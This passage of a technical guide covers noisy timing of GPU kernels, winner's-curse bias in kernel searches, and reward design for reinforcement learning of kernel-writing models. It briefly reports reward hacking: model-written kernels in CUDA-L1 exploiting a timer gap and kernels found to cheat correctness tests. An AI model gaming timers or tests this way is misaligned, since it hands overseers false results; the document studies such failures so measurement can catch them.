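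The balance also depends on the size of the search. Khan and colleagues note that evaluating kernels can be ten times slower than generating them, and that one search used 25,600 evaluations on H100 GPUs for a single kernel. At 10 seconds per timing, running 11 pairs for each candidate would take about 1,560 GPU-hours, compared with 142 for one pair. In a search of that size, it makes sense to screen most candidates with a single pair and save the repeats for those that might replace the current best.

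## Using measured speed as a reinforcement learning reward

A lucky timing in a search can lead to one wrong choice of kernel, but in reinforcement learning each timing changes the model and so affects the kernels it writes later. Training uses many thousands of timings, so much of the random noise can average out. However, a timing error that consistently favours the same kind of code can teach the model to write more of it.

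### How a timing changes the model

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of kernels for one task, and the harness checks and times each kernel and gives it a reward. The training program then calculates an advantage for each one:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation.

The training algorithm adjusts the model to make kernels with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, with larger adjustments for advantages further from zero.

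Dividing by the standard deviation puts all tasks on the same scale, but it also puts noise on the same scale as real differences. Suppose the reward is the measured speedup, and consider two hypothetical groups of eight correct kernels. In the first group, all eight are exactly as fast as the baseline, and noise of about 1% spreads their measured speedups between 0.985 and 1.015. In the second, the true speedups range from 1 to 2, with the same relative spacing.

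| Group | Measured speedups | Standard deviation | Advantage of the fastest | Its advantage without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight equal kernels | 0.985 to 1.015 | 0.009 | 1.6 | 0.015 |
| Real twofold differences | 1 to 2 | 0.31 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

With the division, training reinforces the kernel that happens to measure fastest among eight identical ones as strongly as a kernel that really is twice as fast as the slowest in its group.

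This mainly affects groups in which every kernel is correct and about equally fast. If one of eight kernels fails and gets a reward of zero, the standard deviation rises to about 0.33, and 1% noise moves the other kernels' advantages by only about 0.03. But as the model improves, failures become rarer and the kernels in a group probably become more alike, so near-ties should become more common.

In *AMDKernelVault*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write kernels for AMD GPUs. Training collapsed with the usual division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, and they report that removing the division solved the problem. They point out that correct kernels for tasks of similar difficulty often get almost the same reward, which makes the standard deviation tiny. The result is good evidence against the division, but it doesn't show that timing noise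 caused the collapse, because many early kernels failed to compile or gave wrong results. The paper's explanation is also inconsistent, because the text attributes the collapse to the amplification of small differences, while a table lists advantages of about 10⁻⁸, which would occur only if the rewards in a group were practically identical.

Chambon and colleagues also subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, partly so that a single timing fluctuation in one group of programs does not count as much as real differences in speed in another.

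A compromise would be to add a constant to the standard deviation before dividing. Liu and colleagues' version of the standard formula already includes one, but it is normally tiny and only prevents division by zero. Setting it to 0.05 would reduce the advantage in the table from 1.6 to 0.25 for the equal kernels, and from 1.6 to 1.4 for the kernels with real differences. These figures are only calculated, and the change would need testing in training.

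### Errors that average out and errors that steer the model

Suppose a kernel's reward is its true speedup plus a random error that averages zero. A lucky timing makes that code more likely, and an unlucky timing makes it less likely by the same amount on average. If the training program subtracts the group's mean but does not divide, the average update is the same as with perfect timings. (A ratio of noisy times is slightly too high on average, but at a few percent noise this hardly matters.)

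The noise still slows learning. If the true speedups in a group have a spread of 3% and the noise is 5%, the variance of the rewards is (3² + 5²)/3² ≈ 3.8 times what it would be without noise. Training then needs roughly 3.8 times as many kernels for an equally precise update. If the noise is independent between timings, timing each kernel six times reduces this factor to about 1.5. The repeats save time overall if writing and compiling a kernel takes more than about twice as long as timing it once.

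Dividing by the standard deviation weakens the useful signal, although it does not bias this kind of noise in either direction. In the same example, a kernel that is truly 3% faster than its group's average would have an advantage of 1 with perfect timings, but with 5% noise its average advantage is about 0.51.

Other errors can change what the model learns, even with unlimited data.

A convex reward, which rises increasingly steeply with speed, favours kernels with erratic timings. Suppose the reward is the square of the measured speedup. A kernel that always measures 1 gets a reward of 1. A kernel that measures 0.8 half the time and 1.2 the other half gets an average reward of (0.64 + 1.44)/2, or 1.04. With a linear reward equal to the measured speedup, both kernels would average 1.

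Rewarding an agent for its fastest measurement so far has a similar effect. Submitting more copies of the same kernel raises the expected reward, so the agent could learn to submit more often instead of writing faster code. *CUDA Agent* reports the fastest solution from each run of up to 200 turns as its final result, a best-of-n choice that would encourage extra attempts if it were used as a training reward.

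A threshold can also favour noisy kernels. Suppose a kernel earns a bonus if its measured time is more than 5% below the baseline's, and its true speedup is 1.02. It gets the bonus less than 0.1% of the time if the measured speedup has 1% noise, but 26% of the time if the noise is 5%. Noise has the opposite effect on a kernel with a true speedup of 1.10, which misses the bonus about 20% of the time at 5% noise.

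Systematic errors that depend on the code are the most serious problem, because they push the model in the same direction every time. Suppose a warm cache makes kernels that read a large table measure 3% faster than they would run in the final program. If a group has four such kernels and four others that would be equally fast in the final program, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the table-reading kernels an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Larger batches and more repeats would only make this push more consistent.

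The evidence for these effects varies:

| Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Zero-mean noise slows learning under a linear reward but does not bias it | Follows from the calculation; *CUDA-L1* reports that noise made training less stable |
| Division gives noise in tied groups the same weight as real differences | Follows from the formula; the collapse that Liu and colleagues describe is consistent with it but may have other causes |
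| Convex rewards and thresholds can favour erratic kernels | Argument only |
| A best-so-far reward encourages extra attempts | Argument only, although Hu and Tang measured the same selection bias in searches over prompts |
| Models learn to exploit a recurring timing error | Demonstrated in *CUDA-L1*, where many kernels used a gap in the timer |
| Models drift towards code that a milder error favours, such as a warm cache | Argument only |

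### Four published rewards

*Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari, 2026) uses a fourth reward design, in addition to those in *CUDA-L1*, *CUDA Agent* and *AMDKernelVault*. The table shows the extra reward each design gives a correct kernel for its measured speedup, compared with a correct kernel that matches the baseline's speed. The figures are calculated from the published formulas and leave out penalties for unstable timings.

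| Design | Speedup of 1.05 | Speedup of 1.10 | Speedup of 2 | Maximum | Divides by the group's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CUDA-L1* | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.00 | None | Yes |
| *CUDA Agent* | 0 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 | No |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.375 | 1.5 | No |
| Mahmud and colleagues | 0.07 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 4 | Yes |

#### CUDA-L1: careful timing of the raw speedup

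*CUDA-L1* uses the measured speedup as the reward and focuses mainly on measuring it accurately. Each candidate gets a dedicated GPU for 30 minutes, and the harness runs the baseline and candidate in random order in each round. This produces between tens of thousands and a million speedup ratios. The harness divides them into seven buckets, averages each bucket, and takes the median of the averages. It discards the result if the variance between the averages exceeds 0.005, and otherwise rounds the speedup towards 1, so 1.118 becomes 1.11.

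The variance limit is loose for small speedups and strict for large ones. A variance of 0.005 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.07, or 7% for a speedup near 1. If the seven averages vary independently by that much, their median still has an error of about 3%. At a speedup of 10, variation of 1% between buckets gives a variance of 0.01, so the harness discards the result.

The harness measures a candidate again on a second GPU of the same type if its speedup is above 3 or more than twice the previous maximum. It accepts the result if the two measurements differ by less than 10%. This catches large errors specific to one GPU or one session, but it misses small false gains. A copy of the baseline with a measured speedup of 1.04, or even 1.9, doesn't trigger the check unless the previous maximum was less than half that value. Errors caused by the harness or the code would probably recur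 on the second GPU.

Dividing by the standard deviation can then turn a small error into a large advantage. If seven kernels in a group have a reward of 1.00 and one has 1.01, the last one gets an advantage of 2.65. It would get the same advantage if its speedup were 2. *CUDA-L1* also clips standardised rewards at 1.5 in either direction, which limits the influence of an extreme reward but does not distinguish between these two cases.

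A lucky measurement can also affect later prompts, because each prompt contains two earlier kernels with their speedups and the sampling rule favours groups of kernels with higher scores. The model may therefore see the same lucky result many times. Re-timing kernels before adding them to prompts would reduce this effect.

These precautions also take a lot of GPU time. Timing a group of eight candidates takes four GPU-hours. The paper's ablations, which remove or replace parts of the system, compare training stages and ways of choosing the examples, so they do not show how much each timing precaution contributes.

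#### CUDA Agent: fixed milestones

*CUDA Agent* gives a reward of −1 for an incorrect kernel and 1 for a correct one. The reward rises to 2 if a correct kernel takes more than 5% less time than PyTorch's default mode, and to 3 if it also beats the compiled mode by that margin. Training uses PPO, in which a second model predicts the reward and the update depends on the difference between the actual and predicted rewards.

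The paper compares this reward with the raw speedup over PyTorch's compiled mode.

| Reward | Correct | Faster than compiled PyTorch | Average speedup over compiled PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11 |
| Raw speedup | 96.8% | 60.4% | 1.25 |

The difference is large, but timing noise is probably not the main reason. The training tasks took 1 to 100 milliseconds in PyTorch's default mode, and each timing job ran alone on an NVIDIA H20. The repeat timings by Feng and colleagues imply noise of only about 0.4% for kernels over 1 millisecond on idle H20s. The paper's other explanation, that raw speedup favours easy tasks and outliers, seems more likely. A speedup of 20 on an easy task gives ten times the reward of a speedup of 2 on a hard one, even though the hard task may need better code.

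Small timing errors rarely change a milestone reward when the noise is well below the threshold. With 1% noise in each timing, a kernel that ties the baseline would pass the 5% threshold by luck about once in 7,000 tries. With 5% noise, which is realistic for very short kernels, it would pass 23% of the time, and each false pass earns a full point. A systematic error of 6% could lift every tied kernel over the threshold. If that error comes from a slow baseline timing, it affects the whole group, so GRPO would largely cancel it with a linear reward, but with a milestone reward it changes which kernels pass.

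The milestones also give no extra reward for going from a speedup of 1.06 to 2. The trained model still averaged a speedup of 2.11, perhaps because methods that reliably pass the threshold often give much larger gains.

#### AMDKernelVault: a capped squared logarithm

In Liu and colleagues' design, a kernel gets 0.4 for compiling, another 1.0 for correct results, and a performance reward of

min(0.375 × (log₂ s)², 1.5),

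where s is its speedup and is at least 1. A false speedup of 1.05 therefore adds only 0.002. Without the division by the standard deviation, this small amount stays small. With the division, it could still produce a large advantage in a group of correct, equally fast kernels.

The formula gives a real speedup of 1.05 the same reward of 0.002, so training does very little to encourage small improvements. This matters less early in training, when most of the reward comes from writing code that works. It matters more once the model writes good kernels, because the only gains left may be a few percent.

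The squared logarithm is also convex for small speedups, so one large error adds far more reward than several small ones. A false speedup of 2 adds 0.375, about 200 times as much as a false speedup of 1.05. A false speedup of 4 reaches the cap of 1.5, which is more than the reward for correctness. The cap therefore limits the damage from extreme timings but doesn't eliminate it. Liu and colleagues report that training was not very sensitive to the cap, but they give only a verbal description in a table, without scores.

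#### A clipped logarithm and a stability penalty

Mahmud and colleagues train a model to translate C and PyTorch programs into CUDA. For a correct program, the speed reward is log₂ S, clipped to between −0.5 and 4, where S is the speedup over the original program. Between these limits, each doubling of speed adds 1 to the reward, which stops rising at a speedup of 16. If timing errors are symmetric on a log scale, they average out, except near the clipping limits.

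The reward then subtracts 0.5 times the coefficient of variation of the run times. A kernel with 5% variation loses 0.025, which cancels a measured gain of about 1.7%. If the harness averages five independent runs, this penalty offsets roughly three quarters of a lucky error of one standard deviation in that average. But the penalty is just as large when the error makes the kernel look slower, so it discourages kernels with variable run times without correcting individual measurement errors.

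Five runs are also too few to measure the variation well. With normally distributed noise, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a third. If all five runs share an error, for example because the GPU's clock speed was high throughout, the measured variation can be close to zero and the false gain goes unpenalised. The paper also describes the reported run time as a median in one place and an average in another, and a single slow run would raise an average more than a median.

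The total reward includes a separate score for features of the code, such as how it reads memory. A small neural network learned to predict this score by comparing each task's fastest quarter of kernels with its slowest quarter, so small timing errors would rarely have reversed a comparison. Adding this score raised the average speedup on KernelBench from 4.3 to 6.41. The published comparison does not isolate the effect of the stability penalty. Because training divides by the standard deviation of 16 candidates' rewards, small timing differences can still produce large advantages when the other parts of the reward are nearly equal.

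### Meta's study of noisy rewards for CPU programs

Chambon and colleagues, most of them at Meta, studied the whole process from timing programs to training models. Their models solved competitive-programming problems with code that ran on CPUs, so the numbers do not apply directly to GPU kernels.

The average shift in rank of 41.2 percentile points mentioned earlier arose when the researchers timed programs on the training machines. They fitted a formula to 36,660 pairs of measurements to convert these times into times from an isolated service, but it predicted worse than using the average. They therefore moved all timing to a separate group of CPUs that isolates each run.

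Even with isolation, the service's speed drifted over time, and the rank correlation between stored and fresh timings was only 0.54. Correcting for the drift raised it to 0.96. Since programs from different moments may still not be comparable, training also discards results more than 30 updates old, which improved scores by about 5%.

The researchers also made the tests run longer. The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so a disturbance of a few hundredths of a second could change which solution measured faster. They generated larger inputs and kept only problems on which human solutions differed substantially in speed. These changes raise the true spread s in the reliability formula, while isolation lowers the noise σ. Training on problems without enough spread reduced the share of solutions that were correct and among the fastest 30% by 43.5% relative to training on the filtered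 problems.

In their main results, better tests helped, but the reward mattered too. The following figures are for a 7-billion-parameter model and count solutions that were correct and at least as fast as the top half of human solutions.

| Training reward | Tests | Share of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Original | 18.0% |
| Correctness and average run time | Original | 18.0 to 18.9% |
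| Correctness only | Improved | 20.6% |
| Correctness and average run time | Improved | 21.2 to 21.7% |
| Pass only if correct and in the top 30% for speed | Improved | 31.3% |

Simply adding run time to the reward helped very little, even with isolated timing and longer tests. The successful reward ranks each program against human solutions on every test and averages the ranks. The researchers chose this method after comparing 17 ranking methods under repeated noisy measurements. Its scores changed by about 3 percentile points between reruns, while strong and weak solutions were 47 points apart.

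Coarser rewards also worked better than a continuous one in one comparison. Incorrect programs always got −1, and correct programs got more for running faster. A reward with a single speed threshold reached 29.8% on the measure in the table, one with several steps reached 27.5%, and the continuous one reached 24.3%. These differences are larger than the roughly 2 points of variation the researchers would expect between training runs. They believe the steps filter out some timing noise before it reaches the model. Another possible explanation is that the single threshold gave the model a demanding target close to the one in the final test, while the continuous reward gave credit for every small improvement. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

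Larger training batches raised the share of correct solutions in the top half by up to 35% and in the top 30% by up to 60%, as expected if timing noise averages out over more samples. However, correctness alone also improved by 10 to 25%, so less timing noise cannot be the whole explanation.

Before training, the researchers used a simulator to check whether possible rewards were higher for better solutions. The simulator replaced the model's programs with human solutions and used stored run times. The more consistently a reward rose with solution quality, the better later training went (rank correlation 0.79). Noise in the simulated reward curve did not predict training results (−0.002). This fits the argument that noise which averages out does less harm than a reward that favors worse solutions. But every simulated reward used run times from the isolated and corrected service, so the result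 doesn't show that timing noise is harmless.

Isolation and drift correction should help with GPU kernels too, since Feng and colleagues found that sharing GPUs can reverse the ranking of similar kernels. Only differences between the kernels matter within a GRPO group, so it makes sense to time them all on the same GPU and alternate between them. Using larger inputs to lengthen the measurement is less suitable for kernels that have to stay small, but timing many launches together can lengthen it instead.

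## Re-timing the chosen kernel and judging a claimed speedup

Timing the winning kernel again, with runs that played no part in choosing it, gives an estimate without the bias from selection.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the winner. Save its source code, compiled file and launch settings, and make no more edits. Decide how many sessions to run and how to analyse them.
2. Set aside every timing that the search used, for the baseline as well as the candidate.
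3. Start new processes, preferably on another machine of the kind that will run the kernel. Match the launch mode, cache state and clock policy of the final program.
4. In each process, check the kernel's outputs, warm up both kernels and time them in ABBA order.
5. Turn each process's timings into one log speedup. Average these and calculate a 95% confidence interval from the differences between processes.
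6. Report the new speedup with its interval, even if it is below 1.

Averaging the chosen kernel's old timings with its new ones keeps part of the selection bias. If 50 identical kernels are timed with 5% noise, the winner's first measurement is on average 11.2% too fast. Averaging it with an equally precise new measurement still leaves an average error of 5.6%.

The baseline needs fresh timings because an unusually slow baseline reading raises every candidate's speedup and makes a reported success more likely. Hu and Tang's formula for the overstatement has a separate term for such shared errors, and that term averages zero only with fresh measurements. A saved baseline time is even less useful on a second machine. Chen accepts comparisons between machines only as ratios to a baseline re-timed on each machine.

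The tester should not use the claimed speedup to choose the number of sessions. If each log speedup has 7.1% noise, seven sessions will detect a gain of 8% about 80% of the time. But if the true gain is 2%, seven sessions will detect it only about 10% of the time, and the tester needs 98 sessions to detect it 80% of the time.

It is important to report the result even if it shows no speedup, because publishing only successes is another form of selection. Hu and Tang consider a single candidate that is truly worse than the current version by one standard deviation of the noise. Its measurement error averages zero overall, but when the candidate looks better than the current version, its measurement is on average 1.53 standard deviations too high. With 2% noise, a kernel that is 2% slower than the baseline would therefore show an average gain of about 1% if only the measurements where it looked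 faster were published.

### What re-timing removes

Re-timing the kernel in a fresh session gives a new random error that is independent of the one that helped the kernel win, so the new error averages zero even if the kernel won by luck.

A systematic error that comes back in the second session does not average zero, because the search favoured kernels that benefited from it. Suppose a search picks the best of 50 candidates whose true speeds have a spread of 3%. The timings have 5% random noise, and a warm cache adds a systematic error that varies between candidates with a spread of 2%. The formula for the overstatement then divides the winner's average measured lead of 13.9% into three parts:

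| Part of the lead | Size | After re-timing with the same harness | After re-timing with the right cache state |
|---|---|---|---|
| True difference in speed | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Random noise | 9.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Systematic error | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0 |
| Total | 13.9% | 4.7% | 3.3% |

Re-timing a kernel on a different machine helps only with errors that differ between machines, so it won't catch a faulty timer that both use. Likewise, re-timing Qu and colleagues' kernels on the same unlocked GPUs would probably reproduce the average speedup of 5.30, although the official site measured 4.47.

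*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) shows how far scores fell on remeasurement in a related search, which edited the software around a language model instead of a kernel. The search accepted three versions with scores of 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323. Fresh measurements gave 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305, an average fall of 0.030. The researchers report only the fresh scores.

That fall is larger than choosing between two candidates per round would usually cause. The noise was about 0.023 per run, and each score averaged four runs, so the higher score of two identical versions would be only about 0.006 too high. The acceptance step adds to the bias, as in Hu and Tang's example, and three rounds may not be typical. The same researchers re-measure each accepted version before judging the next one. They started doing this after an earlier search rejected eight candidates in a row because of one lucky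 score.

*KernelOPT* (Poddar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) uses part of this procedure. Its AI agents mostly search using timings of isolated kernels, and a final test then times the assembled program in separate processes. One kernel had a speedup of 30.75 in isolation, but the whole program had a speedup of 0.994. This gap is too large for the winner's curse to explain. The isolated and final timings can have different baselines, and a mismatch in file names may leave the optimised version of the kernel out of the final program.

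The final test also selects by measured speed, because the researchers count a problem as optimised if its speedup is above 1.03. Of 250 problems, 70 pass, including 21 with speedups below 1.1. If 100 programs were exactly as fast as their baselines and each measured speedup had 2% noise, about seven would pass by luck. The paper reports one outcome per problem, so readers cannot tell how many of the 21 small gains would recur. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure variation between runs, and they leave repeating the search and independently timing its winners to future work.

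### Choosing again among the finalists

A team may re-time the five best candidates instead of one, then report the fastest with its new time. This is a sensible way to choose a kernel, but the reported time is still biased because it is again the best of several. If the five are equally fast and the new timings have 2% noise, the winner looks 2.3% too fast on average. The bias is smaller than in the original search because there are fewer candidates and less noise.

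Re-timing the finalists one at a time has a similar problem. Suppose all five are actually only as fast as the baseline, and the team stops at the first one with a measured speedup above 1.03. With 2% noise, the chance of a false success is 7% for one finalist and 30% for five.

*KernelBrain* (Che and Peng, 2026) selects kernels repeatedly during the search. It times every candidate briefly, then puts the best ones through further rounds in which a language model edits them and the harness times them with more repeats. It returns the candidate with the highest score from any round, with a small bonus for later rounds. This uses GPU time well, particularly when candidates differ greatly. In the first round, the fastest attention kernel scored 30.9 times as high as the slowest, while the softmax kernels differed by a factor of only about 1.3. But the winning score is the highest of many measurements,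 so it should not also be used as the final estimate of the kernel's speed.

The remedy is to run a new set of timings on the chosen kernel after the last choice. If it is slower than expected and the team switches to the runner-up, the runner-up needs a new set too, and the report should mention both sets of timings.

### When nobody can re-time the kernel

Sometimes the chosen kernel can't be re-timed because the machine is gone or the reader has only the published data. Three statistical methods can still help judge the claimed speedup if the researchers kept more than the winning kernel's time.

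The simplest method shrinks the winner's lead by the reliability, the share of the variance in measured speeds that comes from real differences:

estimate = average of all candidates + reliability × (winner's measurement − average).

If the average candidate has a log speedup of −2%, the winner has +8% and the reliability is 0.26, the estimate is −2% + 0.26 × 10%, or 0.6%. The method requires every candidate's measured speed and the noise level from repeated timings or an A/A test. It takes no extra GPU time, but it assumes that the true speeds roughly follow a bell curve. Berman and colleagues warn that the estimated spread is unreliable with few candidates, and that the estimate for a truly exceptional winner can be too low. For kernels, it therefore helps to leave out candidates that were far too slow to win.

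The zoom correction by Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, gives a confidence interval instead of a new estimate. A standard correction for picking the best of 50 widens the interval as if all 50 had a good chance of winning. Zrnic and Fithian allow mainly for the candidates close to the winner. In a simple version of the method, the distance r from the winner's measurement down to the lower end of the interval solves

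α = sum over all candidates of S(max(r, (gap − r)/3)).

Here α is 0.05 for a 95% interval, "gap" is how far behind the winner a candidate measured, and S(x) is the chance that a timing error is larger than x in either direction. A candidate close to the winner adds S(r) to the sum, while a distant one adds almost nothing because it could have won only through a very large error. The formula for the upper end uses (gap + r)/3, which can make that side of the interval shorter.

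The following intervals are calculated for the best of 50 candidates with 1% noise.

| The other 49 candidates | Interval below the winner's measurement | Interval above it |
|---|---|---|
| All within 5% of the winner | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| All 8% behind | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Four within 5%, the rest at least 20% behind | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| All at least 20% behind | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The last row is the ordinary interval for a kernel that nobody selected. The method needs a reliable limit on how often errors of each size occur, but it works for any dependence between the candidates' errors and does not require them to be normally distributed. With noise of 5% and 50 close candidates, the interval extends 16.5% in each direction, which is valid but not very informative.

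By the same calculation, any candidate within 2r of the winner could be the fastest. In the first row, a team could therefore choose the simplest kernel among those within 6.6% of the winner.

If the researchers kept the individual timings, they can use sample splitting, choosing the winner from half of the timings and estimating its speed from the other half. This requires no assumptions about the spread of true speeds. It removes the selection bias caused by random noise if the halves are independent, so all timings from the same process should go in the same half.

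Choosing a kernel with only half of the timings makes a wrong choice more likely. Suppose two kernels differ by 2%, and each has 20 independent timings with 5% noise. The formulas by Berman and colleagues give a 10% chance of choosing the slower kernel with all the timings and 19% with half of them. Estimating the winner's speed from the other half also makes the error about 1.4 times as large as it would be with all the timings. Cross-fitting recovers some precision by swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates, but the halves may choose different kernels, in which case the average isn't an estimate of either kernel's speed.

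Berman and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with two options, 20 to 100 observations in total and 20,000 repetitions per setting. The bias was largest when the options tied or nearly tied. Cross-fitting then removed it best, while shrinkage often had the smallest squared error. When the options differed by 0.8 standard deviations of a single observation, the uncorrected measurement was good enough for every purpose they tested. For kernels with 5% noise, this difference would be 4%, although the threshold depends on the number of timings.

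In Zrnic and Fithian's simulations with 10 to 1,000 candidates, their intervals also narrowed as fewer candidates came close to the winner. Another method, which calculates the interval conditional on the chosen candidate having won, often gave very wide intervals. A hybrid of the two methods was usually about as good as theirs, but it requires normally distributed errors with known correlations.

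None of these methods removes systematic error. Shrinkage can even mistake it for real differences in speed, because it recurs in repeated timings.

### What to report

A reader can judge a speedup only with some facts about how the researchers measured it and how they chose the kernel.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Hardware | GPU and CPU models, number of machines, driver and software versions |
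| Clock policy | Locked or unlocked, and the clock speeds recorded during the test |
| Cache state | Warm or cold, and how the harness controlled it |
| Timer | Events, graph replay or CPU clock, and how many launches each reading covers |
| Candidates tried | All of them, including those from abandoned runs |
| Repeats | Runs per process, processes and machines |
| Selection rule | Which measurement decided, any threshold, and how many rounds of choosing there were |
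| Re-timed result | The fresh speedup, its interval, and the original measurement for comparison |
| Failures | Candidates that failed, and how the average counts problems without a faster kernel |

The number of candidates can greatly change how a measured speedup should be interpreted. At 5% noise, the best of ten identical kernels would have a measured speedup of about 1.08. The best of 25,600, the size of the search that Khan and colleagues mention, would have a measured speedup of about 1.22. A report that mentioned only the last ten candidates would leave out most of the selection.

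Papers that report a geometric mean speedup also differ in how they count failures. Poddar and colleagues count a problem as a speedup of 1 when their system falls back on the baseline, which happened on 85 of 250 problems. Zhang and colleagues leave unsolved problems out of the average.

### Large false speedups and the limits of the hardware

The baseline and the correctness tests can matter far more than noise. Zhang and colleagues made two changes to their evaluation that lowered the result for the best of seven language models from 1.43 to 0.88. They let the PyTorch baseline use TF32, a faster mode for matrix multiplication that keeps fewer digits, and they tested each kernel on three hidden variations of the input data as well as the original.

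The effect of each change depended on the type of problem.

| Problems | Original evaluation | After one change | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.37 | 1.17 with hidden tests | 0.90 |
| Chains of operations | 1.67 | 0.88 with the TF32 baseline | 0.85 |

The baseline mattered most for the chains, many of which are dominated by matrix multiplication. The hidden tests had more effect on single operations, where shortcuts are easiest. One kernel was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero but returned its input unchanged. It passed the original test because that test had no negative numbers, and its measured speedup was 374x.

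Noise could not have caused the fall from 1.43 to 0.88. Both figures use the fastest correct kernel out of five, so both include some selection bias, but selecting among five identical kernels would create a gap that large only if each timing had about 42% noise. The 0.88 is probably still slightly too high. If the five kernels for each problem were equally fast, selection would raise the average by about 1% at 1% noise and 6% at 5% noise. With 5% noise, the true figure would be 0.83.

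Zhang and colleagues also had two language models read the code of the 453 kernels that still beat the baseline. After a manual check, four turned out to exploit the test. Code review can find cheating but not lucky timings. The 0.88 is specific to 32-bit arithmetic on one type of GPU. With 16-bit numbers, for which the baseline already uses the fast hardware, the same model reached 1.63 on the chains.

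Precision also affects the results of Poddar and colleagues. They identify 17 problems whose faster kernels use, or may use, less precise arithmetic in matrix multiplications. Counting their speedups as 1 lowers the average speedup on single operations from 1.40 to 1.14. The gains may be real for a user who accepts lower precision, but the comparison is not like for like.

Comparing a kernel's time with the limits of the hardware can expose some large errors. Stanford Scaling Intelligence works through an example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100. This takes about 137 billion operations, and the GPU can do at most about 990 trillion per second, so the arithmetic needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading the inputs and writing the output moves about 96 MB, which takes at least 0.029 milliseconds at 3.35 TB per second. The larger figure is the limit, so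 a measured time below 0.138 milliseconds means something is wrong.

The post adds that even a time very close to the limit is worth rechecking, because real kernels rarely use the hardware perfectly. A kernel that skips the work would often fail this check, and so would one timed on the wrong queue of GPU work.

The speed limit has to be based on the least work that the task requires. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix, for example, needs only one multiplication per entry of the other matrix. Poddar and colleagues report an 88.63x speedup from this shortcut, and a reader who used a limit based on ordinary matrix multiplication could wrongly reject it. A kernel can also beat the limit for main memory without cheating if it reads its data from a warm cache.

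### An audit of a claimed speedup of 1.08

Suppose a team reports that an AI system wrote 50 versions of a kernel that takes 6 microseconds on an H100, and that the fastest version has a speedup of 1.08. That version would take 5.56 microseconds, a saving of 0.44 microseconds, which is less than one step of a timer with a resolution of 0.5 microseconds.

The gain expected from noise alone is the average measured gain of the fastest-timed of 50 exact copies of the baseline, assuming the baseline's time is known exactly.

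| Noise per timing | Average speedup of the best copy | Chance that it reaches 1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.02 | Practically zero |
| 2% | 1.05 | 0.3% |
| 3% | 1.07 | 23% |
| 5% | 1.12 | 96% |

At 5% noise, which is realistic for such a short kernel timed without special care, the measured speedup would usually exceed 1.08 even if the search had found no real improvement. Luck is not a plausible explanation for a speedup of that size if the noise is only 1%.

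The true speedup also depends on how much the candidates differ. If their true speeds have a spread of 3%, the selection formula gives an expected true speedup of about 0.98 at 5% noise and 1.07 at 1% noise, so the same claimed speedup could correspond to a slowdown or a real gain.

If the kernel reads 8 MB and writes 8 MB, moving the data through main memory takes at least 4.8 microseconds, so the claimed 5.56 microseconds is possible. This limit rules out only speedups above 1.26. At the claimed time, the kernel would be using 86% of the maximum memory bandwidth, which is high for such a short run and suggests a warm cache. If it moved 20 MB instead, the minimum would be 5.97 microseconds, and the claimed time would be impossible unless some of the data came from the cache.

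Several missing facts would change the verdict:

| Missing fact | Supports the claim | Weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in an A/A test | About 1% | About 5% |
| Average speedup of all 50 candidates | Near or above 1 | Well below 1 |
| Number of candidates | 50 in total | 50 in the last of many runs |
| Timer | Many launches per reading | One launch per reading |
| Order and clock | Interleaved, with a recorded clock speed | A baseline time saved from another day |
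| Cache state | Same as in the final program | Warm in the test, cold in use |

The average speedup of all 50 candidates is especially useful because picking a winner doesn't affect it. If it is 1.06, the winner is only about 2% ahead of a typical candidate, and selection explains little of the claimed gain. Either most of the new kernels really are faster, or the baseline's measured time was too long.

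Re-timing the kernel would show whether its measured speedup was due to luck. With 7.1% noise in each session's log speedup, 98 sessions would give a 95% interval of about ±1.4%, narrow enough to distinguish a speedup of 0.98 from one of 1.07. At 10 seconds per session, this takes about 16 minutes. If the speedup stays near 1.08, the cache, the clock or the timer could still be distorting it, and the team would have to change those conditions to find out.
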